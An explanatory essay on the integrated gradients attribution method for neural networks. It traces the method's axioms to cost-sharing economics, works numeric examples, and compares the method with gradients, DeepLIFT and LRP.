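# Integrated gradients and its axioms: what was claimed in 2017, what holds for neural networks, and what fails

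## What integrated gradients computes

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It compares the input with a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference between the two outputs among the input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. The number assigned to each feature is its attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and defended it mainly by argument rather than experiment. The paper set out properties that a good attribution method ought to have, called axioms, and argued that integrated gradients has them while most earlier methods lack at least one.

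Integrated gradients is still the most widely used of the methods that add up gradients along a path, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, mentions successful uses in computer vision, molecular modelling and language. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts counterexamples to the mathematical claims made for the method in 2017 and proves theorems to replace those claims.

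### Slopes and contributions

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns one or more others. An image classifier, for example, takes the n pixel intensities x1, …, xn of a greyscale image and returns a score for each label. The score for a single label, such as "dog", is a function F of n variables that is high for images with a dog in them and low for the rest. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) sets up the problem this way.

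Most layers in the network multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add a constant, the bias. A nonlinear function is applied between these layers, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. It has no slope at zero, where the graph has a kink. Kinks cause problems discussed later, so the worked examples below use smooth functions.

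The partial derivative ∂F/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives. Standard software gets it in one backward pass through the network, which takes little compute. Some of the earliest attempts to explain image classifiers displayed the gradient and treated pixels with steeper slopes as more important.

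A feature's slope can differ greatly from its contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments whose combined value after ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so a spare dollar is better put into the second. But if an investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. The first investment contributes more despite its smaller slope. The attribution problem is to determine this kind of contribution for a network, meaning how much of the output of F each feature accounts for at a particular input.

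For a linear function, few people would dispute that each feature's attribution should be its coefficient times its value. The answer is less clear for F(x1, x2) = x1²·x2. At the input (2, 3), the output is 12, and setting either feature to zero reduces it to zero. If a feature's attribution is the drop in output when that feature is set to zero, each feature gets 12, and the attributions add up to 24, twice the output. The two features produce the output jointly, so dividing it between them requires a rule.

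Both examples implicitly use zero as a point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that some such point is unavoidable, because blaming an outcome on a cause means comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. Their baseline x' represents the absence of the cause. For image classifiers they suggest a black image, on which the network's score for any object should be close to zero. The method then divides up the difference F(x) − F(x'). The choice of baseline strongly affects the result, as a later section discusses.

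### The formula

The integrated gradients attribution of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(x' + t(x − x')) dt

The expression x' + t(x − x') is a point on the straight line between the baseline, at t = 0, and the input, at t = 1. For an image with a black baseline, t = ½ gives the same image at half brightness. The partial derivative at that point is the slope of F in the direction of feature i, and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the average slope along the line. The factor in front, x_i − x'_i, is the change in feature i from baseline to input. An attribution is therefore the average slope times this change, as in the investment example but with an average in place of a fixed coefficient. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero.

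The factor x_i − x'_i follows from the chain rule, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains. As t increases, the output changes at the rate

∂F/∂x1 · (x1 − x'1) + … + ∂F/∂xn · (xn − x'n)

Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x'), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating it term by term gives IG_1, IG_2 and so on. For a smooth F, the attributions therefore add up to the change in output, a property called completeness.

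For F = x1²·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the point at time t on the straight line between them is (2t, 3t). The partial derivatives, 2·x1·x2 and x1², equal 12t² and 4t² on this line. Their averages from t = 0 to t = 1 are 4 and 4/3. Multiplying by the distances 2 and 3 gives attributions of 8 and 4, which sum to 12, the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline.

Gradient times input, an older method that needs less computation, skips the averaging. It uses only the slopes at the input, here 12 and 4, and multiplies them by the feature values to get 24 and 12, which sum to 36.

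| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when one feature is set to zero | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The excess arises because gradient times input applies the output's final rate of change to the whole line. The output along the line is 12t³, which grows slowly at first and fast at the end. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) generalizes this. If scaling all inputs by a positive factor α multiplies the output by α^k, then integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by k. Here k = 3, so 24 and 12 become 8 and 4.

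That result applies to ReLU networks without bias terms, where doubling the input doubles the output, so k = 1 and the two methods agree. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that gradient times input adds up to the output in such networks. This can hold for nonlinear functions, although Sarpong and Commey write that it holds only for linear ones. For example, for ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 1), gradient times input gives 3 and −1, which add up to the output, 2. Hesse and colleagues remove the bias terms from ordinary networks, which they found reduces accuracy only slightly, and obtain exact integrated gradients from a single gradient evaluation.

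In most networks, the gradient at the input can also understate how much a feature matters. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, along the line from the baseline to a photograph. The score for the correct label rises early and then levels off. The output barely changes near the full photograph, so the gradient there is small even for pixels on which the network depends heavily. Averaging the gradient over the whole line includes the early stretch where the score rose.

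The averaging takes more computation, since in practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over many points. It also includes inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Jacobian Scopes* gives an example from a language model with an all-zero baseline. Inputs near the baseline are like this, and the gradients there are large enough to dominate the integral, so words early in the text end up with disproportionate influence and obscure the word that determines the prediction. The one-point version has remained in use, partly because it takes less computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers studying the internals of language models rediscovered gradient times input and renamed it attribution patching, and that it is the same as integrated gradients with a single step.

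### Other paths from baseline to input

Nothing so far forces the route to be straight. A path, in the definition of Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, is a continuous curve γ(t) that starts at x' when t = 0, ends at x when t = 1, and consists of smooth pieces, so corners are allowed. Each choice of path yields an attribution method, a path method, which assigns to feature i the number

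∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(γ(t)) · γ_i'(t) dt

Here γ_i'(t) is the rate at which feature i changes at time t. On the straight line, this rate is the constant x_i − x'_i, and the expression reduces to integrated gradients.

A path is monotone if no feature both rises and falls along it, though one feature may rise while another falls. The sketch shows three monotone paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). One goes along the bottom and up the right side, one goes up the left side and along the top, and the third is the diagonal.

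```
 x2
  1  (0,1) ----------> (1,1)  input
       ^              /  ^
       |            /    |
       |          /      |
       |        /        |
       |      /          |
       |    /            |
  0  (0,0) ----------> (1,0)
     baseline                   x1
```

Let F = x1·x2, which goes from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). The slope in x1 is x2, and the slope in x2 is x1. The route along the bottom changes x1 first, while x2 is 0, so the slope in x1 is 0 and x1 gets no attribution. Then x2 changes while x1 is 1, so x2 gets all of it, and the attributions are (0, 1). The route up the left side changes x2 first and gives (1, 0). On the diagonal, both slopes equal t, which averages ½, so the attributions are (½, ½).

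Lerma and Lucas point out that for this function, feature 1's attribution is the area under the path and feature 2's is the area above it. The curve x2 = x1², which lies below the diagonal, gives (⅓, ⅔). The two areas always fill the unit square, so their total is the same for every path. Sarpong and Commey note that for path methods in general, the path determines how the total is split among the features, while the total itself depends only on the endpoints.

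Paths that turn back can give a feature a negative share even when raising that feature never lowers the output anywhere in the square. For example, a path that starts at (0, 0), goes once around the square counterclockwise, and then runs along the bottom and up the right side gives attributions of (−1, 2), which still add up to 1. Whether such paths are allowed matters for the claim that only path methods satisfy certain axioms, and the 2017 paper is unclear about this. Its text describes paths that interpolate monotonically and its figure shows only monotone ones, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that its formal definition omits the condition.

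### Why axioms rather than tests

If every path splits the same total differently, we need evidence that the straight line gives the right split. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the tests then in use and found them inadequate. One test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score falls, but the score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike anything the network saw in training. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network may legitimately rely on the surroundings. In the paper's photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, some of the attribution falls on the leaf.

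A poor result on such a test may come from the altered data, from a network that has learned something odd, or from the attribution method itself. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that no test its authors could think of separated these possibilities. One can prove or refute on paper that a method satisfies an axiom, without any test images.

An experiment by Ancona and colleagues shows that removal tests are hard to interpret. They gave a network that recognises handwritten digits an image of a zero, then deleted pixels in the order suggested by each of two methods. At first, the one-pixel-at-a-time method (the first row of the table above) made the score fall faster. After about 20 deletions, integrated gradients did better. They interpret this to mean that the first method captures what each pixel does alone and integrated gradients captures what many pixels do together,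 so the test compares methods that measure different things.

Attribution methods have remained hard to test since 2017. A later test deletes the top-ranked features and retrains the network on the altered images, so that the network has been trained on the kind of image it is tested on. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings on this test. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) trace much of this result to the test itself. The procedure deletes from the top of the ranking, so features with strongly negative attributions stay in the image, and the retrained network can learn to recognise the object from them. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features instead of deleting them, which removes this distortion, but they acknowledge that there is still no correct explanation to compare against.

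The axioms constrain the method, but whether integrated gradients satisfies them depends on the function F to which one applies it.

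## The origin of the axioms in cost sharing, 1974 to 2004

Economists had worked out most of these axioms, and the formula itself, decades before anyone applied them to neural networks. They wanted to divide the total cost of a good or service among its users. Each user demands some quantity, and a cost function F gives the total cost of meeting all the demands together. Billera, Heath and Raanan proposed telephone rates of this kind in 1978, and Cornell University adopted them for its internal billing, according to *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982).

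The division is easy if each user's demand adds a fixed amount to the total. It becomes hard when the cost of serving one user depends on what the others order. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, give an example with two suppliers and two destinations. Suppose that two warehouses hold 20 loads each, that two towns need 20 loads each, and that delivering one load costs the following:

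| | To town 1 | To town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From warehouse 1 | $10 | $15 |
| From warehouse 2 | $1,000 | $1,500 |

The cheapest plan supplies town 2 from warehouse 1 and town 1 from warehouse 2, and costs $20,300. If each town pays for its own deliveries, town 1 pays $20,000 and town 2 pays $300. Yet town 1 is cheaper to reach from either warehouse. It is supplied from warehouse 2 only because supplying town 2 from there would cost even more. Samet and colleagues argue that town 1 should therefore pay less per load than town 2.

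Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, match the parts of this problem with those of the attribution problem. With the zero point added, the correspondence is:

| Cost sharing | Attribution |
|---|---|
| A user's demand | A feature's value |
| Cost function | Model |
| Total cost | Change in output from the baseline |
| A user's share of the cost | A feature's attribution |
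| No demand from anyone | Baseline |
| Shares add up to the total cost | Completeness |

### Aumann–Shapley: all demands grow together

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each member receives the average amount by which their arrival changes the total, taken over all the orders in which the members could join. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the rule to games with a continuum of players, in which no single player noticeably affects the total.

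To apply this to goods, Samet and colleagues imagine several types of corn piled into one heap, with the heap as the continuum of players. If the grains join in random order, the part of the heap that has joined at any moment contains the types in almost exactly the same proportions as the whole. A grain that joins at that moment adds the marginal cost of its type, meaning the cost of one more small unit, at a point where every demand has reached the same fraction t of its final size. Averaging over t gives the Aumann–Shapley price of good i:

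p_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(t·x) dt

A user who demands x_i units pays x_i times p_i. This is the integrated gradients formula with a baseline of zero.

Suppose two departments share a workshop where q units of work cost q³ thousand dollars. Department A needs 1 unit and department B needs 2, so the total cost is $27,000. When the workshop has met a fraction t of each department's demand, it has produced 3t units, and the marginal cost is 3·(3t)² = 27t² thousand dollars per unit. The average of 27t² from t = 0 to t = 1 is 9, so the departments pay $9,000 per unit, which comes to $9,000 for A and $18,000 for B.

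The same averaging gives the prices for the two towns. Until each town has half its loads, warehouse 1 supplies both, and an extra load costs $10 for town 1 and $15 for town 2. After that, an extra load for town 1 has to come from warehouse 2, at $1,000. An extra load for town 2 still comes from warehouse 1, at $15, but it pushes one of town 1's loads to warehouse 2, which adds $990, for a total of $1,005. The average is $505 per load for town 1 and $510 for town 2, so the towns pay $10,100 and $10,200, which add up to $20,300.

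### Shapley–Shubik: one user at a time

One can also apply the 1953 rule directly, with the users as the players. According to Shubik (1984), *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, the suggestion that Shapley's axioms could be reinterpreted in this way dates to 1962. In the resulting Shapley–Shubik method, users join one at a time. Each user brings their whole demand and pays the increase in cost they cause. A user's share is the average of this payment over all possible orders.

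If department A comes first, it pays $1,000 and B pays the remaining $26,000. If B comes first, it pays $8,000 and A pays $19,000. On average A pays $10,000 and B pays $17,000. The two departments receive the same product, but A pays $10,000 per unit and B only $8,500.

In the path picture from the previous section, Aumann–Shapley follows the diagonal from zero to the final demands, while Shapley–Shubik averages over the routes along the edges. Shapley–Shubik needs no derivatives because it uses the cost function only at the corners, where each user has either their full demand or none, but n users have 2ⁿ corners to evaluate. The version for models, the baseline Shapley value, also needs no derivatives, and its number of evaluations likewise grows exponentially with the number of features.

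### Axioms in place of game theory

In 1982 two pairs of economists showed that one could justify the Aumann–Shapley prices without any infinite game. Billera and Heath proved in *Allocation of Shared Costs* that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe this characterisation as resting on proportionality, the idea that users of one and the same good should pay in proportion to the amounts they take. Mirman and Tauman, in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, derived the prices from axioms that mention only costs and quantities. There are five of them, and Samet and Tauman give everyday reasons for most:

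- **Cost sharing.** The payments add up to the total cost.
- **Additivity.** If the cost is the sum of a labour cost and a raw-materials cost, each price is the sum of the price for labour and the price for raw materials.
- **Positivity.** If producing more never lowers the cost, no price is negative.
- **Consistency.** Goods with the same effect on cost have the same price. If a factory's cost depends only on how many cars it makes, red cars and blue cars both sell at the price of a car.
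- **Rescaling.** Measuring a good in tons instead of kilograms multiplies its price by 1,000 and changes nothing else.

For cost functions that have continuous derivatives and are zero at zero demand, only the Aumann–Shapley prices satisfy all five.

Dummy is not on the list because it follows from the other axioms, as Haimanko (2001) shows in *Cost sharing*. Suppose a good with price p has no effect on the cost. It can be split into two brands, so that a unit of the first counts as one third of a unit of the old good and a unit of the second as two thirds. By consistency and rescaling, the brands have prices p/3 and 2p/3. But neither brand affects the cost, so they are interchangeable and must have equal prices, which is possible only if p = 0.

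Samet and Tauman's proof of the main theorem shows what each axiom contributes. They start with a single good, where additivity and positivity force the price to be some weighted average of the marginal cost between zero and the final quantity, up to a constant factor. Consistency and rescaling extend this to costs that depend on a weighted total of several goods, such as (2x1 + 3x2)³. Every polynomial that is zero at zero demand is a combination of such powers, so additivity extends the result to all of these polynomials. Finally, polynomials approximate every smooth cost function, and positivity not only prevents negative prices but also ensures that a small change in marginal costs changes prices only slightly.

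The argument uses completeness, the requirement that the payments equal the cost, only in its last step. Without it, the other four axioms restrict the method to the diagonal but allow any weighting of the points along it. Putting all the weight on the endpoint gives marginal cost pricing, which charges everyone the marginal cost at the final quantities. This is the economists' counterpart of gradient times input, and it has the same defect. It would charge the two departments $27,000 per unit and collect $81,000 for work that cost $27,000. Adding completeness leaves only the uniform weighting, which gives the Aumann–Shapley prices.

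Young gave a different kind of characterisation in 1985. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, it uses symmetric monotonicity, roughly the condition that a good with higher marginal costs throughout should not have a lower price. All these theorems single out the same method, but each assumes something that excludes other methods, some of which also have attractive properties.

### No method has every desirable property

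Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1999, asked how many of these properties a method can combine. They took additivity and dummy for granted and considered four further axioms:

- **Scale invariance.** A change in the unit of measurement of a good leaves the shares unchanged.
- **Demand monotonicity.** A user who demands more never pays less.
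- **Average cost pricing.** When all users demand the same good, everyone pays the same price per unit.
- **Upper bound.** When all users demand the same good, no one's share exceeds a certain cap.

Friedman and Moulin found that a method satisfying additivity and dummy can satisfy at most two of these four axioms. Only three pairs are possible, and each determines a method or a family of methods.

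| Method | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Average cost pricing | Upper bound | Workshop bill, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | yes | no | yes | no | $9,000 and $18,000 |
| Random order methods, including Shapley–Shubik | yes | yes | no | no | $10,000 and $17,000 (Shapley–Shubik) |
| Serial cost sharing | no | yes | no | yes | $4,000 and $23,000 |

Serial cost sharing raises all demands at the same speed, and each one stops when it reaches its final size. In the workshop, both orders grow to 1 unit, and the departments split the cost up to that point, 2³ = 8 thousand dollars, equally. Department B then pays the rest alone. This protects small users from the costs that large users add, but "the same speed" depends on the units used to measure each order. If department A counts its order as 2 half-units, both orders reach their final size together, the path becomes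 the diagonal, and A's bill rises from $4,000 to $9,000.

Aumann–Shapley can fail demand monotonicity when the goods differ. An example is the cost function F = 216·(x1·x2/(x1 + x2))², in dollars, with user 2 demanding 1 unit. If user 1 demands 2 units, the total is $96 and user 1 pays $32. If user 1 demands 5 units, the total rises to $150, but user 1 pays only $25. User 2's good is scarcer relative to user 1's along the second diagonal, so each extra unit of user 1's good adds less to the cost. Shapley–Shubik would charge user 1 $48 in the first case and $75 in the second.

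Integrated gradients inherits this behaviour. Even if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, a larger value of that feature can receive a smaller attribution. Whether this is a defect depends on the use. In cost sharing, users who can cut their bills by ordering more have an incentive to waste, but no such incentive arises when the features are pixels. Scale invariance matters at least as much for models as for cost sharing. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of temperature, which should receive the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Their version of the axiom covers changes of zero point as well as unit, because the two scales differ in both.

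### Friedman's theorem

All three methods in the table are built from paths. Friedman showed that this holds for every method satisfying the basic axioms, first in a working paper, *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, and then with a direct proof in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). The 2017 paper on integrated gradients relied on this theorem, so its argument depends on the theorem's exact conditions.

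In the restatement by Lundstrom and colleagues, the theorem covers cost functions F that have continuous partial derivatives, never decrease when any demand increases, and satisfy F(0) = 0. It covers methods that divide the cost relative to zero demand and never assign a negative share. For such methods, the following two statements are equivalent:

1. The method satisfies completeness, dummy and additivity.
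2. For each list of demands x there is a probability distribution over the monotone paths from 0 to x, and every user's share is the average of their shares along those paths, whatever the cost function.

The distribution may change with the demands but not with the cost function. Aumann–Shapley puts all the probability on the diagonal, and serial cost sharing puts it all on one bent path. Shapley–Shubik spreads it equally over the edge routes, one for each order of the users. The theorem excludes every method that is not an average of monotone path methods, but it still allows many others, so singling out the diagonal requires further axioms.

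Additivity is weaker than the linearity axiom of 2017, which also covers multiplying a function by a constant, but the difference disappears for costs because shares cannot be negative. Additivity alone implies that multiplying every cost by a positive rational number, such as 2 or 1/2, multiplies every share by the same number. With nonnegative shares, this holds for all positive multiples.

Most of the theorem's conditions are easy to accept for costs. Zero demand costs nothing if there are no fixed costs, and it is the obvious point of comparison because a user who orders nothing should owe nothing. A larger order cannot cost less than a smaller one, because a producer could fill the smaller order by making the larger one and throwing the surplus away. And if extra demand never lowers the cost, no user should be paid for ordering. This last condition keeps the paths monotone. Demand never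 falls along a monotone path, and marginal cost is never negative, so no share can be negative. A path that doubles back can produce a negative share, as the loop around the square did in the previous section.

Additivity lets an accountant divide the bill item by item. Dummy expresses a principle of fairness, that no one should pay for costs they do not cause. Postal services follow a competing principle, that equal demands should cost the same, when they charge the same for rural and urban letters. The competing principle has much less appeal for attribution, because it would give credit to features that do not affect the model's output.

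Smoothness is the least natural condition, even for costs. The cheapest way of meeting demand often changes abruptly, as it did when warehouse 1 ran out, and the cost function then has a kink. A single kink on the diagonal does not affect the average. But Samet and colleagues noted in 1984 that for F = max(x1, x2) and demands of (1, 1), every point on the diagonal is a kink, so the Aumann–Shapley formula is undefined. Haimanko later found a replacement formula that works for two classes of cost functions with kinks, one of them the non-decreasing piecewise linear functions. It averages the slopes in randomly chosen directions around each point of the diagonal. This method divides the cost equally in the example above, and it is the only one on either class that satisfies the five axioms.

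The conditions on sign cause a problem when F is a neural network. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so some attributions have to be negative. For this reason, Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem does not carry over to networks as it stands. Samet and Tauman had stated positivity in a form that avoids this problem. They allowed cost functions to rise or fall but applied the axiom only to those that never fall. Lundstrom and colleagues added nearly the same condition in 2022 and called it non-decreasing positivity.

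## The axioms of 2017 and the methods they ruled out

Most of the axioms in the 2017 paper have counterparts in cost sharing. The two that Sundararajan and colleagues put first, sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance, are not among the economists' axioms. They called these two fundamental and used them to reject the methods then used to explain neural networks. They used the other four, completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry preservation, later, to argue for integrated gradients. The proofs below are for smooth functions. Some examples use ReLUs, but their paths meet kinks only at single points, which do not affect an average along the path.

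### Sensitivity(a)

If the baseline and the input differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero attribution for that feature, because only that feature can explain the change in output.

Gradients fail this requirement on a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays at 1, a flattening called saturation. Moving from the baseline 0 to the input 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so integrated gradients multiplies the average slope of ½ by the distance 2 and gets 1.

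Sundararajan and colleagues blame saturation when gradient pictures highlight irrelevant parts of an image, as happens with their photograph of a fireboat. They have the same worry about LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input. If the network is flat in that whole neighbourhood, the simple model will be flat too.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation fail as well, for a different reason. Both modify backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients. The pass starts with the number 1 at the output and multiplies this signal by each weight on the way back. At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation passes the signal on if the unit's input was positive and blocks it otherwise. Deconvolution instead blocks the signal only if it is negative. Guided backpropagation applies both blocking rules. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter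 Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) explains that dropping negative signals puts the focus on the parts of an image where the network detects the class.

The counterexample in the 2017 paper is the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

With x1 fixed at 3, raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The signal that arrives at the unit ReLU(x2) is −1, so both methods drop it and give x2 an attribution of zero. The unit is on at this input and the ordinary gradient is −1, so saturation does not explain the failure, although the paper's main text attributes it to units that are off at the input. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) interprets the two methods more charitably, as showing which input patterns relate to the output rather than how much each feature contributed.

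The proof that integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity(a) has two steps. Features that do not change get zero because of the factor x_i − x'_i. By completeness, the remaining feature gets the whole difference F(x) − F(x'), which is not zero. The 2017 paper omits the first step and says that completeness implies sensitivity(a). Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this implication holds for monotone path methods but not for attribution methods in general. For example, a method that always gives the whole difference to feature 1 satisfies completeness, but it gives feature 2 nothing even when only feature 2 has changed.

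A path that doubles back can fail in the same way. Let F = x2·(1 − x1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (0, 1). The path moves x1 from 0 to 1, then x2 from 0 to 1, then x1 back to 0. F stays at zero while x2 moves, so x2 gets zero attribution. F rises to 1 as x1 moves back, so x1 gets all the attribution, although its value is the same in the input and the baseline. This cannot happen on a monotone path, because a feature that ends where it started never moves. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) calls the missing premise, that unchanged features get zero attribution, "missingness" and uses it explicitly in its proof.

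Ancona and colleagues give a good reason for not holding gradients to this axiom. They call a slope at the input a local attribution and a contribution relative to a baseline a global one. Zero is the correct local attribution for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, and someone looking for the smallest change that would fool a network needs the local attribution. They add that an explanation usually requires the global one. On this view, the axiom shows that gradients measure something different, not that they are wrong.

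The axiom is also weak. It applies only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature, whereas a photograph differs from a black image in nearly every pixel. Any non-zero attribution satisfies it, even one with the wrong sign.

### Implementation invariance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Implementation invariance requires functionally equivalent networks to get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that assigning credit for an output to the input features makes no reference to how the network is built. They also point out that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so two different sets of weights can produce the same function. Training may end at either set, depending on where it started, and they consider it undesirable for an explanation to depend on which set it reached.

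Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance because two functions that agree everywhere have the same partial derivatives, and the formula uses nothing else about the network. Backpropagation computes these derivatives through the hidden units, but by the chain rule the result is the same for any implementation of the function. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) still uses this argument for expected gradients, a variant that averages over many baselines. When that average is estimated from a single random baseline, two runs on the same network can give different attributions, so Hesse and colleagues list the one-sample version as failing the axiom.

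To show that two other methods fail, the 2017 paper compares the network f above with

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks differ only in where they subtract 1. If x1 is at least 1, then ReLU(x1) − 1 and ReLU(x1 − 1) are equal, and so are the outputs. If x1 is below 1, both outputs are zero. The networks are therefore equivalent. Both give 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

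On the straight line, the point at time t is (3t, t), and the output is ReLU(2t − 1). The output stays at 0 until t = ½, and after that its slopes are 1 in x1 and −1 in x2. The average slopes over the whole line are therefore ½ and −½, and multiplying them by the distances 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the baseline and the input. For each ReLU it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in the unit's input, and uses this ratio in the backward pass in place of the slope. This solves the saturation problem. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the unit's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½ and x gets 1, as with integrated gradients. But the two equivalent networks get different results:

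- In f, the input of the final unit goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½. The inner units have a ratio of 1. The attributions are 3 · ½ = 1.5 for x1 and −1 · ½ = −0.5 for x2.
- In g, the input of ReLU(x1 − 1) goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of ⅔. The final unit goes from 0 to 1 in both, a ratio of 1. The attributions are 3 · ⅔ = 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.

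Sundararajan and colleagues give the cause as the failure of the chain rule for finite differences. The inequality they print to express this is actually an equality, because it involves a single quantity at each stage and the middle terms cancel:

(Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δg) = Δf/Δg

The chain rule fails only when a unit combines several inputs. At such a unit, DeepLIFT applies the same ratio to every input, and that ratio depends on the combined change in all of them. In f, the final unit subtracts 1, which scales down the contributions of both features, whereas g subtracts 1 before x2 comes in, which scales down only the contribution of x1. The place of the subtraction makes no difference to a derivative, because a derivative describes an infinitesimal change, for which the effects of separate inputs add up.

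Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and, at each unit, divides the value it receives among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions to its sum. The result depends on whether biases also receive a share. The final unit of f adds 3 from x1, −1 from x2 and −1 from the bias, for a total of 1. If the bias receives no share, x1 and x2 divide the output in the proportion 3 to −1, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. The same rule gives 2 and −1 for g, so this version fails. If the bias receives a share, x1 gets 3 and x2 gets −1 in both networks.

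| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, biases take no share | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, biases take a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The values in the last row agree because this version of LRP equals gradient times input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, as Ancona and colleagues prove. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by a different method. The 2017 verdict is therefore too broad for ReLU networks. This version satisfies implementation invariance but not completeness, since 3 and −1 add up to 2 and the output is 1. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that LRP preserves the total from layer to layer only if the network has no biases or the rule ignores them. A user of LRP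 on a network with biases has to give up either implementation invariance or completeness.

With other nonlinearities, even the version that attributes part of the output to biases fails. For example, tanh(x) equals 2σ(2x) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid function. The attribution to x is tanh(x) if a network computes this function with a single tanh unit, but tanh(x) + 1 if it uses a sigmoid unit and a bias of −1.

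The 2017 paper also says that LRP, like DeepLIFT, avoids the sensitivity problem by using a baseline, but the LRP rules described here don't use one. In the saturation example, the hidden unit is off at x = 2 and contributes nothing to the output, so these rules assign zero to x under either treatment of the biases.

### The case for explaining the implementation

The developers of LRP use the network's structure on purpose. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that this produces robust explanations in about the time of one backward pass and avoids the noise that affects gradients in deep networks. They acknowledge that, in return, someone has to design the backward pass for each type of layer. They also observe that there is no generally accepted definition of an explanation, or of the axioms it must satisfy. These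 arguments support the view that LRP's benefits justify the design work, but they don't show that implementation invariance is a bad requirement. Pahde and colleagues, who include two of LRP's main developers, write that invariance is desirable from a functional perspective, and that LRP takes a different perspective by explaining predictions as messages passed between units.

A more fundamental objection is that the way a network computes its output is part of what needs explaining. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) distinguishes between a function and a mechanism when discussing the kind of knowledge an AI system needs. In one of its examples, blowing air into a balloon moves a lever. A function from air to lever position predicts the lever's position but does not capture the mechanism, so it does not predict what would happen if someone pinched the balloon.

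The networks f and g, which give the same output on every input, also respond differently to a change inside them. At the input (3, 0) both output 2. Halving the value of the hidden unit that carries x1 lowers the output of f to 0.5, but that of g only to 1. This difference matters to anyone who plans to edit or prune a network.

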